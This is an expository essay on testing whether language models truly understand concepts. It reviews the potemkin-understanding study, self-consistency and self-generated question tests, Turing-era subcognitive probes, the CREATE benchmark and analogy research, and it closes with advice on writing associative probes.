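Suppose people get haiku wrong in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because both groups call it a haiku and only people who know the pattern reject it. But a model might check the first two lines and ignore the third. It would reject the 5-8-5 poem too, but accept one with lines of five, seven and nine syllables. The teacher had no reason to include a question that would catch this error, because no person in the example makes it.

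Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages in the story about Potemkin. A model has it if its interpretation agrees with *f\** on a keystone but not everywhere, and each item it gets wrong is a *potemkin*. Keystones are a valid test for models if *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as *F*ₕ or a subset of it. So an exam written for people is a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model's possible misunderstandings are ones that people have too.

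That seems logically right. If potemkins exist, passing a keystone no longer proves that a model understands. But if they are rare, passing may still be very good evidence, so how much the argument matters depends on how common potemkins are.

### The rhyme that GPT-4o got wrong

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". The scheme required a rhyme for "out", such as "stout", but GPT-4o produced "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

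Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers, but a distracted person might write "soft", which sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", and admit the mistake as soon as someone pointed it out. The example would be stronger evidence if GPT-4o made the same error in many poems, since a person who can explain the rhyme scheme would rarely do that. One poem can't show this, so their case depends mostly on the larger test.

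### Thirty-two concepts and three tasks

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it. They asked seven models (Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) to define each concept. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2 per cent of them correct.

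If a model had defined a concept correctly, its answers on three kinds of task counted towards its score:

- *Classification*: say whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- *Generation*: produce an instance that meets extra conditions, such as a paradox about friendship that contains the word "gravity".
- *Editing*: change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

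The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong, with one adjustment. Guessing gives the right answer to half of all yes-or-no questions, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification to make a rate of 1 mean "no better than guessing". The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The models therefore got about 27.5 per cent of the classification questions wrong, and 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks. (The conference version of the paper prints an overall classification rate of 0.44, but its figures for the individual models are the same and average 0.55.)

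A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling seems designed to inflate the numbers. The doubling does confuse readers who take 0.55 as the share of wrong answers, but correcting for guesses is reasonable. The critique then wrongly halves all three rates, which gives 20 per cent for generation and editing. The paper doubled only the classification rate, so the other two error rates are 40 per cent.

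The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in each domain, with the doubling removed. Each figure is a simple average of the seven models' rates.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The biases were the hardest concepts to classify and the easiest to generate, while game theory was the reverse. If the models hadn't grasped these concepts, they should have done badly at both tasks. A good part of the error probably comes from the tasks themselves.

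### Contestable labels, hard tasks and slips

For the biases, the classification examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the correct answer. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and never lets him see her phone. Sensible people could disagree about whether he shows "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that other people have selfish motives. If the psychologists split two to one, a model that agreed with the minority would have its answer counted as a potemkin.

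The game theory labels are much more reliable, because a program checked the answers to the generation tasks, but the tasks were hard. One was to write a table of payoffs in which each of two players has three choices and an exact number of the nine outcomes are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Sometimes the table also couldn't contain the same number twice. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task that counted towards their rates. A student who understood Pareto optimality might also fail the table task, at least without writing out the working.

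Some of the literary tasks have a different problem. A model receives text as tokens, which don't directly show how a word sounds or how many syllables it has, so it may know what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables. That is a real weakness in writing poetry, but an evaluator could infer little from it about the model's grasp of a concept such as inflation.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether people might fail these tasks too. They reply with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. In one, GPT-4o correctly states that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then fails to give a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (anything between 5 and 9 would work). This error is hard to excuse, but the researchers chose the examples and didn't give people the full set of tasks, so the human failure rate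 is unknown. The guess in the LessWrong critique, that it would be above zero but well below the models' rates, is plausible but untested.

The framework also doesn't allow for slips. It treats a model's interpretation as a fixed function, and a single wrong value makes the function incorrect. By that standard, someone who can define a prime number but says that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) doesn't understand primes, though people would normally say she made a mistake. To tell a slip from a misconception, an evaluator can check whether the errors follow a pattern. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables makes the same error every time, while someone who miscounts gets only some haiku wrong. The difference may not matter much to a pupil with an unreliable tutor, but it affects what to do next, because more time to check may fix slips but won't fix a misconception.

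### Whether a model agrees with itself

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for this difference. They asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own example and asked whether it was a true instance. A model might offer "time" and "mine" as a *slant rhyme* (a near rhyme) and later answer that they are not one. The researchers called such disagreement *incoherence* and doubled its rate too, so that a score of 1 again means "no better than guessing".

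The scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, with an overall score of 0.22. Each score is twice the rate of inconsistency, so o3-mini was inconsistent about 1.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o about 32 per cent. In game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, a rate of 52 per cent, which is slightly worse than chance.

This test needs no outside labels, so it avoids the dispute over Reddit posts, but it can't detect a consistent mistake. A model that believed haiku had a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would write them that way, approve of them and appear perfectly consistent. A high inconsistency score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model holds two conflicting ideas of a concept. Making a valid payoff table is harder than checking one, so a model may often produce a bad table and then rightly reject it.

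DeepSeek-R1, for example, never contradicted itself about the biases, yet it got about 41 per cent of the classification questions wrong by the psychologists' labels. So it seems to have had a stable idea of each bias that differed from the majority's. The scores don't show whether that was a misconception or a defensible reading of ambiguous posts.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, all scored below the overall figure for incoherence. That fits the idea that many of the contradictions were slips. But Gemini 2.0, which isn't a reasoning model, also scored only 0.09.

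### The "lower bound"

The researchers also built a fully automatic test, which they say gives a lower bound on the potemkin rate. It starts from questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answers one correctly, it writes and answers five more questions about the same concept, and also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers in separate queries. It should approve the originals and reject the altered ones, and any other verdict counts as a potemkin.

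In the paper's example, a model correctly says that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then writes a question about two people, where the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. The model answers "third cousins", which is right because the two share great-great-grandparents, but then grades its answer as wrong.

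The overall rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so 31 per cent of the verdicts differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the true rate can only be higher. If the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood either when it answered or when it graded, depending on whether the answer was wrong or right. If it approves a wrong answer that it had offered as correct, it misunderstood both times, and the test does not detect either error.

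The reasoning works only if every unexpected verdict comes from misunderstanding the concept, but there are other possible causes. The model may write an ambiguous question, or fail to put a real error into the altered answer. The grading instructions say to approve an answer only if it is completely correct, including its reasoning, so a strict grader may reject an answer that is mostly right. A grader that approved everything would get half the verdicts wrong and score 1, regardless of what it understood. Gemini 2.0's score of 0.86 might come partly from approving answers too readily.

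The two automatic tests also differ widely on which models are worst, though they should roughly agree if both measure how well a model understands concepts. Claude 3.5 has nearly the highest incoherence and the lowest "lower bound" (0.36), while Gemini 2.0 has low incoherence and the highest "lower bound". The LessWrong critique describes a similar mismatch among the reasoning models but offers no explanation. A safer name for the "lower bound" would be "rate of self-disagreement on self-written questions".

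### Is one definition enough?

The weakest part of the study is its claim that a correct definition is a keystone for people. The LessWrong critique points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the paper gives no way to prove that any set of questions is a keystone.

A potemkin is by definition a failure that no human misunderstanding could produce. If plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy but not recognise it, then a model that does the same has failed the way a student who crammed would, which undermines the paper's claim about non-human misunderstanding. This wouldn't reassure an evaluator who is looking for rote reproduction, because a crammed definition is reproduced by rote.

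Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this and tried larger keystones. In a simulation, they required a correct definition plus *k* correct classifications, then measured how often a model got all ten further classification questions right. This share rose from 0.19 with no classifications required to 0.40 with four. They call the gain modest, though it more than doubles the share. Ten in a row is also a strict standard. If each answer had an independent 91 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all ten right only about 39 per cent of the time. The simulation therefore shows that a definition plus four correct classifications is far from proof of understanding, but that the four classifications are well worth asking for.

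An evaluator can make a test of definitions harder to pass by rote by asking the model to judge false ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test that used definitions researchers had falsified, for instance by leaving something out. No model caught the problem in 69 of them. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected, sometimes because they filled in the missing part without saying so. Some of the omissions were minor, as the paper acknowledges, so a careful engineer might have accepted those definitions too. But a model that can recite a definition and can't tell when an essential condition is missing has probably learned the wording better than the concept.

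No known study has replicated the potemkin study on models from late 2025 or 2026. All nine models it tested are now well behind the leading ones, so its rates shouldn't be quoted as facts about current systems. Its design is still useful, and anyone with access to a newer model can repeat most of it.

### Questions drawn from the model's own explanation

In a related test, *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025), a model writes a detailed explanation of a concept, writes multiple-choice questions based on that explanation, and later answers them without seeing the explanation again. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro tested five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject categories in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Each question also appeared in three paraphrases.

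The models generally did worse on these questions than on MMLU-Pro itself, and the gap was larger in subjects where they had scored well on MMLU-Pro, such as biology and psychology. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that models can explain things they don't fully understand.

A simpler possibility is that models aren't very good at writing exams. The model writes both the questions and the answer key, so if the key is wrong, a correct answer later counts as an error. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model can write easy questions or repeat the same mistake in the key and the answer.

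The paper's summary says that scores on the test correlate strongly with MMLU-Pro scores, and that the test could therefore rank models without any outside data. The correlation is 0.361, which the body of the paper more accurately calls moderate. Squaring it shows that one set of scores accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in the other, which is too little for ranking models.

Across four wordings of a question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose about 1.1 different answers on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 1.6 (converted from the paper's consistency scores of 0.97 and 0.85). So rewording alone rarely changed the best models' answers and can't explain much of their drop.

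### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

When a model fails to apply a concept, it may lack knowledge that the task requires, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*. They gave models pairs of American patents with very similar text and asked whether both described the same invention. The right answer was always no, because patent examiners had judged each invention to be new.

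Most of the models appeared to do well when asked "Are they different?" The researchers then asked "Are they the same?" about the same kind of pair. One version of Mistral tended to answer yes to both questions, and a small Qwen model tended to answer no to both. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model discussed earlier, labelled about 70 per cent of the pairs the same. An evaluator can also ask the opposite of any yes-or-no question, which takes one extra query and shows when a model tends to give the same answer to both.

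To find out why Llama failed, the researchers had it write, for each patent, six questions about background knowledge that would help. Giving Llama the questions alone helped a little. Adding its own answers helped a lot, and adding answers based on scientific papers instead helped somewhat more. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed but hadn't used it.

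That may be right, but the experiment's design favours that conclusion. Every pair described two different inventions, so anything that made the model less inclined to say "same" would look like better understanding. Six questions and answers about each patent might do that just by giving the model more details to contrast. Including pairs that described the same invention would have shown whether the model was getting better at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones. The researchers tried rewritten descriptions of a single invention, but as a separate task.

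When a model misapplies a concept, an evaluator can check whether it had the relevant knowledge. Suppose a model says that a one-off rise in the price of coffee is inflation. The evaluator can ask it in a fresh conversation whether inflation concerns one price or prices in general, then repeat the coffee question with the model's own answer included. If the model now gets the question right, it had the knowledge. The evaluator should still record a failure to use it unprompted, because users won't usually know which reminder to give.

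### Applying a theory to an invented case

Rhyme schemes have clear rules, but many technical topics are more like theories, which take judgement to apply. A good test case for these topics is one where a model that relied on the talking points would reach the wrong verdict.

Two theories of justice can serve as an example. Under John Rawls's difference principle, inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if people acquired their property fairly and transferred it voluntarily. The stock summary is that Rawls favors equality and Nozick defends property owners.

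Suppose a village depends on one well. Two generations ago a man took it from its owners by force, and his granddaughter now sells the water. She is rich, but she runs the well so efficiently that even the poorest villagers are better off than they would be under any other arrangement. A model that follows the talking points will generate the answer that Rawls would object to her wealth and Nozick would defend it. The principles suggest nearly the opposite. Rawls's difference principle allows the inequality, although he would first ask whether the villagers have equal liberties and fair opportunities. Nozick would want the village to put the theft right, even though the villagers benefit from how the granddaughter runs the well.

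The evaluator can learn more from this case by changing one fact at a time. If the grandfather had bought the well fairly, only the verdict from Nozick's principle should change. If the arrangement made the poorest villagers worse off, only the verdict from the difference principle should change. Making either change, both or neither gives four versions of the story, and a model working from the talking points will tend to give the same pair of verdicts for all of them.

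Using another model to mark such answers is risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tests models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4 per cent on the legal knowledge part when it had access to retrieved legal texts. In the practical part, which requires writing a judgment, experienced members of the chamber found what they called "cardinal errors". When a language model marked the judgments, its grades differed substantially from theirs.

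Evidence from Vietnamese law is similar. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) found that models were much better at rephrasing legal articles than at applying them to new situations. A common error was to give a relevant example and draw the wrong legal conclusion from it. The models included GPT-4o and Grok-1, so this result also concerns older systems.

*KLEAR* (2026), a more recent study, gives a better idea of where application goes wrong. It tested three Korean models and used an automatic classifier to sort their wrong answers by cause. Failures to apply knowledge made up 67 per cent of the errors at one level of difficulty in application and 73 per cent at the next, compared with 42 and 44 per cent on the benchmark questions from which the researchers had built the test. These high figures are unsurprising, because the new questions were meant to require application. The more useful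 finding is that in over half of all the errors, the model stated a rule correctly but misjudged when the rule applied.

Test cases may be most useful close to the edge of a rule, where its conditions only just hold or fail. To test the concept of inflation, an evaluator could describe a country where a drought doubles the price of bread, but rents and fuel prices fall enough to keep the average price level unchanged. A model that has learned only that inflation means rising prices will probably call this inflation.

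## Asking for connections the training text is unlikely to contain

A drought that doubles the price of bread is still an economics example, and a model may have read many like it. An evaluator can move further from familiar material by asking how a topic relates to something people rarely discuss with it. For example, she could ask what inflation has in common with standing ovations. Someone who understands inflation might answer that an ovation means less once audiences stand for every show, much as a banknote buys less once prices have risen. They might add that nobody saves or lends ovations, so the comparison doesn't extend to pensioners whose savings lose value or borrowers whose debts become easier to repay.

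A model with only the talking points could adapt the old phrase about too much money chasing too few goods, and answer that too many ovations are chasing too few performances. That sounds clever but is wrong, because ovations lose their meaning when people stop reserving them for good performances, not when there are too few shows.

An *associative probe* is a question that asks a model to find, judge or explain a connection its training text is unlikely to contain. It relies on a version of the quick-probe assumption, since the evaluator hopes that a few unusual links will show how well the model has connected the rest of the topic. The idea is older than language models and began as a way to identify computers posing as people.

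### Dry leaves and teddy bears

Robert French (1988), in *Subcognitive Probing*, called a question *subcognitive* if it reveals something about the unconscious network of associations that people build up over a lifetime. Some of his questions measured reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just read "bread", for example. Others asked for ratings out of ten. Two of these, from French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, are:

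- Rate "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous female film star.
- Rate dry leaves as hiding places.

"Flugly" is a terrible name for a film star but would suit a teddy bear, perhaps because it sounds a bit like "snuggly" and "cuddly". French rated dry leaves about 4 as a hiding place. No dictionary says that children hide in piles of leaves, but most people who read the question will think of it.

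French wanted to use such questions in the Turing test. The interrogator would put them to other people beforehand, then see which of the two candidates answered more like those people. In 1988 he thought one assistant's answers would be enough, but in *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) he wanted a large random sample, whose answers would form a "human subcognitive profile". He expected the profile to expose any computer that hadn't lived a human life.

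French also thought these ratings drew on the same ability as making analogies. To rate radios as musical instruments, which he suggested would get a 3 or 4, a person has to notice that both make sounds for people to listen to, and perhaps remember that John Cage wrote a piece for radios. Making an analogy likewise means seeing two apparently unrelated situations as examples of the same thing.

But French did not think failing his questions showed a lack of intelligence. He compared the Turing test to a test for flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders certify something as able to fly only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on radar, so helicopters fail. He accepted that many intelligent people would fail his test too, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities.

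French's way of scoring these questions therefore shows how closely a system resembles the average member of a culture. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model understands inflation needs to score them differently. The dispute over French's version is still useful to her, though, because it was about how far text alone can supply associations.

### Looking for associations with a search engine

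Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, set out to show that a computer without a body could answer French's questions. His program sent queries to AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages, and measured how often words occurred together. For two terms *x* and *y*, the basic score was

score = (pages with *x* near *y*) / (pages with *y*),

where "near" meant within ten words. For his questions about names and about musical instruments, Turney then stretched the scores so that the lowest in each set became 1 and the highest became 10.

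"Flugly" was too rare to search for, so Turney used any capitalised word beginning with "Flu". On pages that contained "actress" and "glamorous", such a word appeared near "actress" in 1 case out of 12,216. The figure was 4 out of 21,682 for an accountant in a film and 421 out of 508,833 for a teddy bear, presumably because many bears are called Fluffy. The resulting ratings were 1 for the actress, 2 for the accountant and 10 for the teddy bear. As musical instruments, banana peels got 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10. Turney allowed himself one attempt at each question and fixed the method before he ran any searches. In an informal survey, colleagues found the answers human-like.

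The results were weaker evidence than they looked. Stretching the scores guaranteed a 1 and a 10 in both of these sets, so the program could get only the order and the middle rating wrong, and a random order of three items is right one time in six. Some counts were also tiny. The "actress" rating came from a single page about a milk advertisement, where the word beginning with "Flu" was "Fluid". Turney found this himself while checking whether any of the rarer matches came from French's own papers, an early test for contamination.

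In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) tested the program on new questions. They had it and 26 American undergraduates rate how much lawyers are like various things. The students rated lawyers as most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated them as least like slimeballs and most like computers, cats and telephones.

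Another test depended less on taste. French and Labiouse had the program rate ten men's names and ten women's names, first as names for a father and then as names for a mother. It rated "John" best for both, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99. The program had no way to represent the fact that fathers are men, and texts that mention fathers usually mention mothers too, so a name that often appears near "father" often appears near "mother" as well.

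Yet the same program had answered 74 per cent of 80 synonym questions correctly on a vocabulary exam, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent. French and Labiouse had a good explanation for this. Writers dislike repeating a word, so they put synonyms close together, and a program that only measures closeness will find them. Closeness helps less with rating a banana split as medicine, because few pages mention both. A person has to find a situation in which a banana split does some of what medicine does, and she may remember getting ice cream after having her tonsils out.

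### What language models did to each side's case

Turney's general claim looks much stronger now, because language models learn mostly from text and can discuss hiding places or invented names at length. French's prediction that such associations could come only from living a human life looks correspondingly weaker.

French and Labiouse's point about counting still holds, however. Knowing that "John" and "mother" often occur together doesn't help much in predicting the next word of a story about somebody's mother. A network has to keep track of who is who, and training rewards it for learning that mothers are women. So the success of language models suggests that text contains many of the relations and contexts that Turney's program missed, and that a learner needs a better method than pair counts to extract them.

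Models' associations still differ from people's. In *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, Song, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and various older programs that represent words as lists of numbers on five word-association tasks. One task was to recover a word from five others that people connect with it, such as "air" from "plane", "fresh", "water", "breathe" and "force". Another was to choose the closest pair among "fence", "mask" and "salt", for which four in five people choose "fence" and "mask". Neither kind of system was human-like on all five tasks. The language models were better at retrieving words, while the older programs were better at pairing concepts.

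French and Labiouse argued in 2001 that a clever interrogator could drop every question a program answered well and keep the rest. That would probably still work for a while. But language models expose a flaw in French's scoring method. Suppose people give dry leaves an average rating of 4, and a typical person's rating is two points away from that. A model that has learned the average and answers 4 will be closer to the profile than nearly any person, so the interrogator will take it for the human. She could look for suspiciously average answers instead, but that would test for something even further from understanding.

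### CREATE and the search for strong, varied paths

An evaluator can grade a connection on how good it is, whether or not most people would have made it. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues did this with the CREATE benchmark, released in March 2026. It measures what they call associative creativity, the ability to draw new but meaningful connections between concepts.

CREATE has 931 queries built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each query asks for different ways to connect a named thing, usually a person, gene or chemical compound, with some member of a group. One asks for connections between the film director Jean-Pierre Jeunet and someone nominated for a European award for animated films. Only one model found the connection through Yolande Moreau, who acted in Jeunet's film *Micmacs* and voiced a character in *Mia and the Migoo*, which was nominated for such an award.

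A link in a path is stronger if fewer things could take part in it. An actress has fewer stepfathers than co-stars, so a link through a stepfather is stronger. Being citizens of the same large country is a very weak link. CREATE uses a language model to estimate how many things could be at either end of a link, takes the larger number, and converts it into a score on a five-point scale. The strength of the whole path, *f*(*u*), is the score of its weakest link, or 0 if any link is false.

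The benchmark then gives a whole set of paths, *U*, a score called *creative utility*:

*s*(*U*) = max Σ γ^(*i*−1) · *f*(*u*ᵢ) · min *d*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ), with the minimum over all *j* < *i*.

The scoring program puts the paths in order and adds up their strengths, with two discounts. The factor *d*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the distance between a path and the most similar path before it, so a near-copy adds almost nothing to the score. The first path has no earlier path to compare with, so *d* does not reduce it. The factor γ, called patience, makes each later path count a little less. The formula takes the maximum over possible orders, which the program approximates by always choosing next the path that adds the most.

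Here is a toy example with invented facts and a patience of 0.9. A model has to connect a film director with a winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and it offers three paths:

- She made a documentary about a prizewinner (strength 4).
- Her usual cameraman worked on that documentary (strength 4, distance 0.1 from the first path).
- She went to a small school where another prizewinner had taught (strength 3, distance 0.9 from both of the others).

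The documentary comes first and adds 4. The school comes second and adds 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.43. The cameraman adds only 0.81 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.32, so the total is about 6.75. If the cameraman path had been just as strong but as different from the others as the school is, the total would have been 9.43. If the model had made up the school, that path would have scored nothing and the total would have been 4.36.

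The table gives some of the results at a patience of 0.9. The path counts include only paths the scoring program accepted as valid and true.

| Model | Creative utility | Paths per query | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 12.03 | 18.8 | 19,090 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.41 | 6.0 | 1,770 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning | 10.16 | 15.5 | 23,480 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.39 | 6.1 | 1,076 |
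| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 7.03 | 5.0 | 1,918 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, high reasoning | 5.36 | 3.2 | 2,150 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.68 | 1.7 | 373 |

Gemini 3 Pro came close to GPT-5 with a third as many paths, mainly because its paths differed more from one another. The Claude models offered few paths, which Wadhwa and colleagues attribute to caution about facts. If so, their low scores partly reflect how sure the models have to be before they answer, and aren't a reliable measure of the connections they could make.

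Longer reasoning helped some models much more than others. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 7.03 to 10.16 between low and high reasoning effort, though it used twelve times as many tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less than half a point. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, beat GPT-5-mini at medium effort.

The models also tended to find the same connections. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how far each strong path was from its nearest neighbour among all the answers they had collected, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.02 for GPT-5, 0.03 for GPT-4.1 and 0.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Even the most distinctive path each of these models found for a query was only 0.08 to 0.12 away on average. Paths less than about 0.24 apart are almost always variations on one connection. Telling a model to "be creative" hardly changed this. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking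 for a different one worked better, raising GPT-5-mini's figure for the most distinctive path from 0.07 to 0.15.

Low distinctiveness isn't necessarily a fault, because good models should find the same connections if only a few strong ones exist. But it means that an evaluator impressed by a model's unexpected link should try the question on a few other models. If they all make the same link, it was probably less unexpected than she thought.

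The automatic marking is a weak point. The researchers checked 346 links by hand and compared the results with the judging model's. The model rejected 94 per cent of the false links but accepted only 77 per cent of the true ones, and nearly half of the links it rejected were true (its precision was 0.52). One rejected link reduces a path's score to 0. If the model's mistakes are independent, a path of three true links has a 46 per cent chance (0.77³) of having them all accepted. The utility scores are therefore probably too low, perhaps more so for longer paths, which are more likely to include a wrongly rejected link.

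CREATE would make a poor test of understanding, and Wadhwa and colleagues don't present it as one. Another of their examples connects the children's musician Ella Jenkins with progressive rock through St Louis, where she was born and where a progressive rock band formed. The connection is true, and few people would think of it, but it explains nothing about either kind of music. A model that had memorised a huge number of birthplaces and film credits could do well by searching them, because only the combination of facts has to be new.

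### Analogies between words

An analogy is more constrained than a path because the same relation has to hold on both sides. The simplest kind is the word analogy, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman".

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave 846 of these to six models, with the last word missing, and compared the models' answers with ones that other researchers had collected from people. They then recruited 390 people to rate a large sample of the completed analogies from 1 to 7 on how similar the two relations were. On average, raters scored the answers of five of the six models higher than the human ones. The largest difference, for GPT-5-mini, was 0.18 points. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to…", models answered "shock", which raters scored at 6.38. The best human answer was "chaos",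 at 5.62.

Most of the models' advantage came from the long tail of weak human answers, which varied more than the models' did. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers from each side, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. So the result shows that models more consistently produce the sort of answer people give when they do well, not that models find relations people can't.

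Liu and colleagues argue that the models were unlikely to be copying, since about 59 per cent of the models' distinct answers were ones that no person in the data had given for the same problem. This is weak evidence, because an answer that a few dozen volunteers didn't think of may still be common in training text. For example, the models' most common completion for "beggar is to poverty as child is to…" was "innocence", a word that is very unlikely to be rare near "child".

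A further analysis shows how far a model could get without using the relation at all. In a standard set of word vectors, the relation between two words corresponds to the difference between their vectors, so the ideal last word *D* satisfies

*D* ≈ *C* + (*B* − *A*).

This is the parallelogram in the title. A cruder rule ignores *A* and *B* and picks words similar to *C*. When each rule ranked about 2.2 million words, 89 per cent of the models' answers fell in the crude rule's top 0.1 per cent, against 86 per cent for the parallelogram. The top 0.1 per cent is a generous target of some 2,200 words, but the result means that many decent answers are also just words related to *C*. Raters, however, preferred answers that fitted the parallelogram better, and mere similarity to *C* did not raise an answer's rating.

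Some disagreements between people and models are useful for designing probes. For "diary is to person as biography is to…", people answered "author" and models answered "subject". Both answers are sensible, because a diary is both by and about a person. A marker can't tell from the last word alone which relation the model used, or whether it used one, so she has to ask.

### Analogies between stories

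Longer analogies are less prone to this kind of ambiguity. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. A model read one story, scored 20 others on how parallel they were to it, and succeeded if it ranked those with the same proverb highest. Some of the wrong stories had similar characters or settings but a different moral, so a model that relied on surface similarity would score them too high.

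GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82 on a measure where 1 means every true match ranked above every false one. Small versions of Llama scored 0.35. The larger models evidently relied on much more than surface similarity, although proverbs are among the most familiar morals. A model could label each story "slow and steady wins the race" or "hindsight is 20/20" and compare the labels. That takes some abstraction, but it would work much less well for a moral that no proverb expresses.

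The study's title comes from a second task, finding parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. A small Llama model scored 0.18 when asked directly, but a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes internally while processing the text scored 0.93. The researchers conclude that the model contained information about the parallels that it didn't use in its answers.

Another of their results makes this doubtful. Parallel phrases in a sermon usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, so the classifier may have been relying on position. The prompted model couldn't do that as easily, because the researchers had shuffled the candidates to remove such cues. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 is less striking than it would be if both figures came from the same task, because only the classifier had the most useful clue.

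*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) also supports the idea that a model can represent a relation but fail to use it. It examined how models solve analogies internally and found that applying a relation was often as much of a bottleneck as encoding it. When a model gives a poor analogy, an evaluator can test for this by naming the relation and asking again.

### What an unusual connection is evidence of

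A model that makes an obscure link may be recalling it from its training text. For example, a model might connect inflation with the ridges on the edge of a coin. Histories of money often explain that mints added ridges to stop people shaving off the silver, which was one way money used to lose its value. An evaluator who doesn't know the history of coinage will give the model credit for an idea already in those histories.

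A new link may also be false, like the claim that ovations were chasing too few performances. This is the greater danger with current models, because they write equally well whether or not an analogy holds. Almost any two things have something in common. Inflation and ivy both grow, spread and damage old structures, and a paragraph could make that comparison sound wise, but it would not help anyone predict what inflation will do next.

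Failure is ambiguous too. The people who completed the word analogies often gave weak answers, although the people who rated those answers could recognise better ones. Time pressure or a poor memory for words might explain this, and neither has much to do with grasping the relation. Many good economists would struggle to compare inflation with a standing ovation, and some would call the question silly, but that wouldn't mean they didn't understand inflation. A model may also fail because it knows too little about the other half of the comparison. The evaluator can check this by asking about that half separately.

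For these reasons, she should ask a model to judge connections as well as produce them. Asking it to produce a connection tests fluency and memory along with understanding. Its judgment of a connection she supplies depends less on what it happens to recall, and she can mark that judgment against a right answer.

### Writing a good associative probe

Most importantly, the connection should have a consequence that someone can check. To test whether a model understands the difference between a wage in pounds and what that wage will buy, an evaluator could ask how that difference resembles the problem of measuring sea level at a harbour where the land is sinking. If the harbour's gauge shows the sea rising by 8 millimetres a year and the land is sinking by 5, the sea itself is rising by 3. In the same way, if wages rise by 8 per cent and prices by 5, workers can buy roughly 3 per cent more.

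She can now change the numbers. Suppose another gauge shows a rise of 2 millimetres while the land sinks by 5, and she asks what the sea is doing there and what the matching case would be for wages. The correct answer is that the sea is falling, and that the matching workers have had a pay rise but are poorer than before. A model that has only noticed that both subjects involve something going up has no reason to say this.

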